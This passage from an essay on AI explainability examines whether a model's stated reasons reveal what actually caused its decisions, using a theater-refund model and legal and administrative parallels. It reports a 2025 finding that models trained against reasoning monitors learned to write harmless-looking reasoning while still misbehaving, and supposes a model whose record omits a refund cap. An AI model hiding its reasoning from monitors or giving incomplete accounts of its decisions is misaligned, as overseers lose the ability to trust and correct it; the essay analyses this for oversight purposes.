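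But the model may really have been responding to a dozen angry emails from Saturday's customers, in which case its explanation would be poor evidence of how it decides. The manager would find this out when a more patient audience sat through the same delay without complaining and got nothing.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* discusses a medical version of this problem. A model might reach the correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the explanation to check the diagnosis, but the explanation could hide a systematic error in how the model matches cases, and that error could harm the next patient.

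The paper is therefore right that the text alone can't establish what caused the model's decision, and that anyone who needs to know the cause should test for it. METR is also right that unfaithful text can still be strong evidence of particular things, such as whether a model used a clue. A reason used as an argument doesn't have to be faithful, and the manager can rely on it once she has checked it.

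Even then, she can check only the arguments she sees. If the policy also caps refunds for delays at half the ticket price, and the model leaves this out, its record will look sound to anyone who doesn't open the policy. She could ask another model to make the best case against the refunds, and it might mention the cap.

Kolt and colleagues' proposal for legally valid justifications is mainly about whether a model's arguments are valid, which a court can decide without knowing what caused the model's output. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that current methods often fail to identify the reasons for a model's output. They hope that such justifications will help where people can no longer oversee AI systems directly. But a system that capable could probably write a valid justification for either of two opposite decisions whenever the law permits both. The justification would show that the decision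 was lawful, but people would still need another way to find out why the system made it.

### What happens when people reward good reasons

If people reward reasons for looking good, the reasons may improve while the decisions stay the same. Caputo describes how this pressure affects agencies. Courts often lack the expertise to judge whether a technical decision is correct, so they check the procedure and the explanation. Agencies respond partly with what he calls "defensive documentation." The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change the number in one of its limits on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the APA requires only a "concise general statement."

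Some of those pages presumably answer serious objections, but a court sees only the explanation, not the thinking behind it. An agency can improve its chances in court by thinking harder or by hiring better drafters.

Record-keeping can have a similar effect inside companies. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about the records organizations keep for accountability. Most who had noticed a change in their organization thought it was for the better. Others described colleagues who adjusted the content or timing of records, or falsified them.

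Training can put the same pressure on a model, because it reinforces whatever raises the model's score. Suppose the theater's supplier trains the model on scores for how convincing its records are. The model can raise its score by reading instructions more carefully, but also by making the same refunds and describing them better. The second can happen even if nobody intends it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers included monitoring of the reasoning in the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

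The supplier could score the model's refund decisions instead. An experienced clerk would receive the same instructions and policy, decide on the refunds without seeing the model's record, and compare the results. Better wording would then not raise the model's score. The supplier could also reward explanations that correctly predict what the model does when someone changes the prompt, as Hase and Potts did.

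Caputo proposes a similar change in the law, which he calls "deference to audit." Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI tools for quality, fairness and accuracy. Agencies would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He expects less paperwork overall because one audit could cover many decisions.

The theater would learn more about the model's general reliability from an audit of this kind than from a well-written record. But even if the audit showed that the model made the same decision as the clerk for 97 percent of customers, a Saturday customer who got no refund would still need to know which policy the model had applied to her. Otherwise she could not point out that it was the old policy.
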